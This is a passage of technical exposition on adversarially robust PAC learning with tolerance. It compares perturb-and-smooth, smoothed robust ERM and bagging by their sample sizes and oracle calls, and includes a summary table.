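For γ = 1, the first factor is 2 in one dimension and 1,024 in ten. For the 3,072 colour values of a small image, it is about 10^925. Reducing γ to 0.1 raises the ten-dimensional factor to 26 billion. (The theorem also covers other distance measures. The exponent is then proportional to the doubling dimension, which measures how many balls of half the radius are needed to cover a ball.)

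A single call is enough here even though U(x) is infinite. This does not contradict the lower bound of log |U| calls, which uses perturbation sets with no geometric structure and a base learner of fixed accuracy. Perturb-and-smooth requires a much more accurate base learner in high dimensions.

Prediction takes less computation than certification. The published proof ensures that the classifier is wrong on at most a third of each small ball, so a majority vote over about 125 random points in the ball gives the right label for a given input with probability 99.9%. The method does not extend to the agnostic setting, because the factor (1 + 1/γ)^p would multiply the best hypothesis's error as well as ε.

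Ashtiani and colleagues removed the exponential factor with a second learner, which boosts hypotheses on the larger balls and smooths their vote. The error of a boosted vote falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the number needed to reach the required accuracy is proportional to p log(1 + 1/γ), plus a term logarithmic in m. Each round's hypothesis depends on about d training examples. The sample size is therefore about d·p·log(1 + 1/γ)/ε, with ε² replacing ε in the agnostic setting. But this learner relies on a compression argument and is much more complicated than perturb-and-smooth.

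### Smoothing a single robust ERM

The same researchers published a simpler learner in 2025 in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*. It calls RERM once on the original training set, with V as the perturbation map, and smooths the result over balls of radius γr. In the realizable setting for V, it needs about

d·(log d + p·log(1 + 1/γ)) / ε training examples,

apart from other logarithmic factors and the term for δ. With d = 10, p = 3,072 and γ = 1, this is about 31,000/ε.

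The proof replaces each infinite ball with a finite list of points, which the learner never has to construct. For every x, there is a list of about d·(1 + 1/γ)^p points in V(x) such that any hypothesis in H that is wrong on a third or more of some small ball is also wrong at a listed point. If the smoothed predictor makes a robust mistake on x, the hypothesis from RERM must therefore be wrong at a point on the list. The bound for finite perturbation sets, d log |U|/ε, then applies to the lists, and its logarithm turns the exponential in p into a factor of p.

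It does need RERM for the larger balls, a much stronger oracle than the ordinary learner in perturb-and-smooth. A variant in the same paper runs RERM on the points of an explicit grid that lie in each V(x), then gives every test input the label predicted at its nearest grid point. If the grid is fine enough, the nearest grid point to any z in U(x) lies in V(x), so a predictor that is right on all the grid points in V(x) becomes robust on U(x). This variant also works in the agnostic setting.

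The last step of the argument holds for any predictor, including a majority vote, so tolerance lets every reduction for finite perturbation sets also handle balls. In the realizable setting, a developer with an exact ERM can call it once on the grid points of all the training examples, and a developer with only an ordinary PAC learner can use the general reduction. Both methods require listing the grid points, which is practical only in low dimensions. With ten dimensions and γ = 1, there are about 250,000 grid points per example.

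### Removing the dimension

In the 2026 bagging theorem, the sample size no longer depends on p or γ. Montasser notes that about d/ε examples are enough for balls of any dimension. The theorem also needs no tolerance, because it only assumes that some hypothesis is robust against U itself. However, bagging needs a number of RERM calls proportional to d*.

| Method | Oracle | Calls | Training examples | Radius at which some hypothesis must be robust |
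|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb-and-smooth | PAC learner | 1 | (1 + 1/γ)^p·d/ε | (1 + γ)r |
| Smoothed RERM | RERM | 1 | d·p·log(1 + 1/γ)/ε | (1 + γ)r |
| Bagging | RERM | d* | d/ε | r |

The table covers the realizable setting and omits constants, smaller logarithmic factors and the terms for δ. For a class with d = 10 and d* = 1,024 on small colour images, bagging reduces the sample size from about 31,000/ε to the order of 10/ε but needs on the order of a thousand RERM calls instead of one. For linear predictors, d* is proportional to p, so the number of calls also grows with the dimension.
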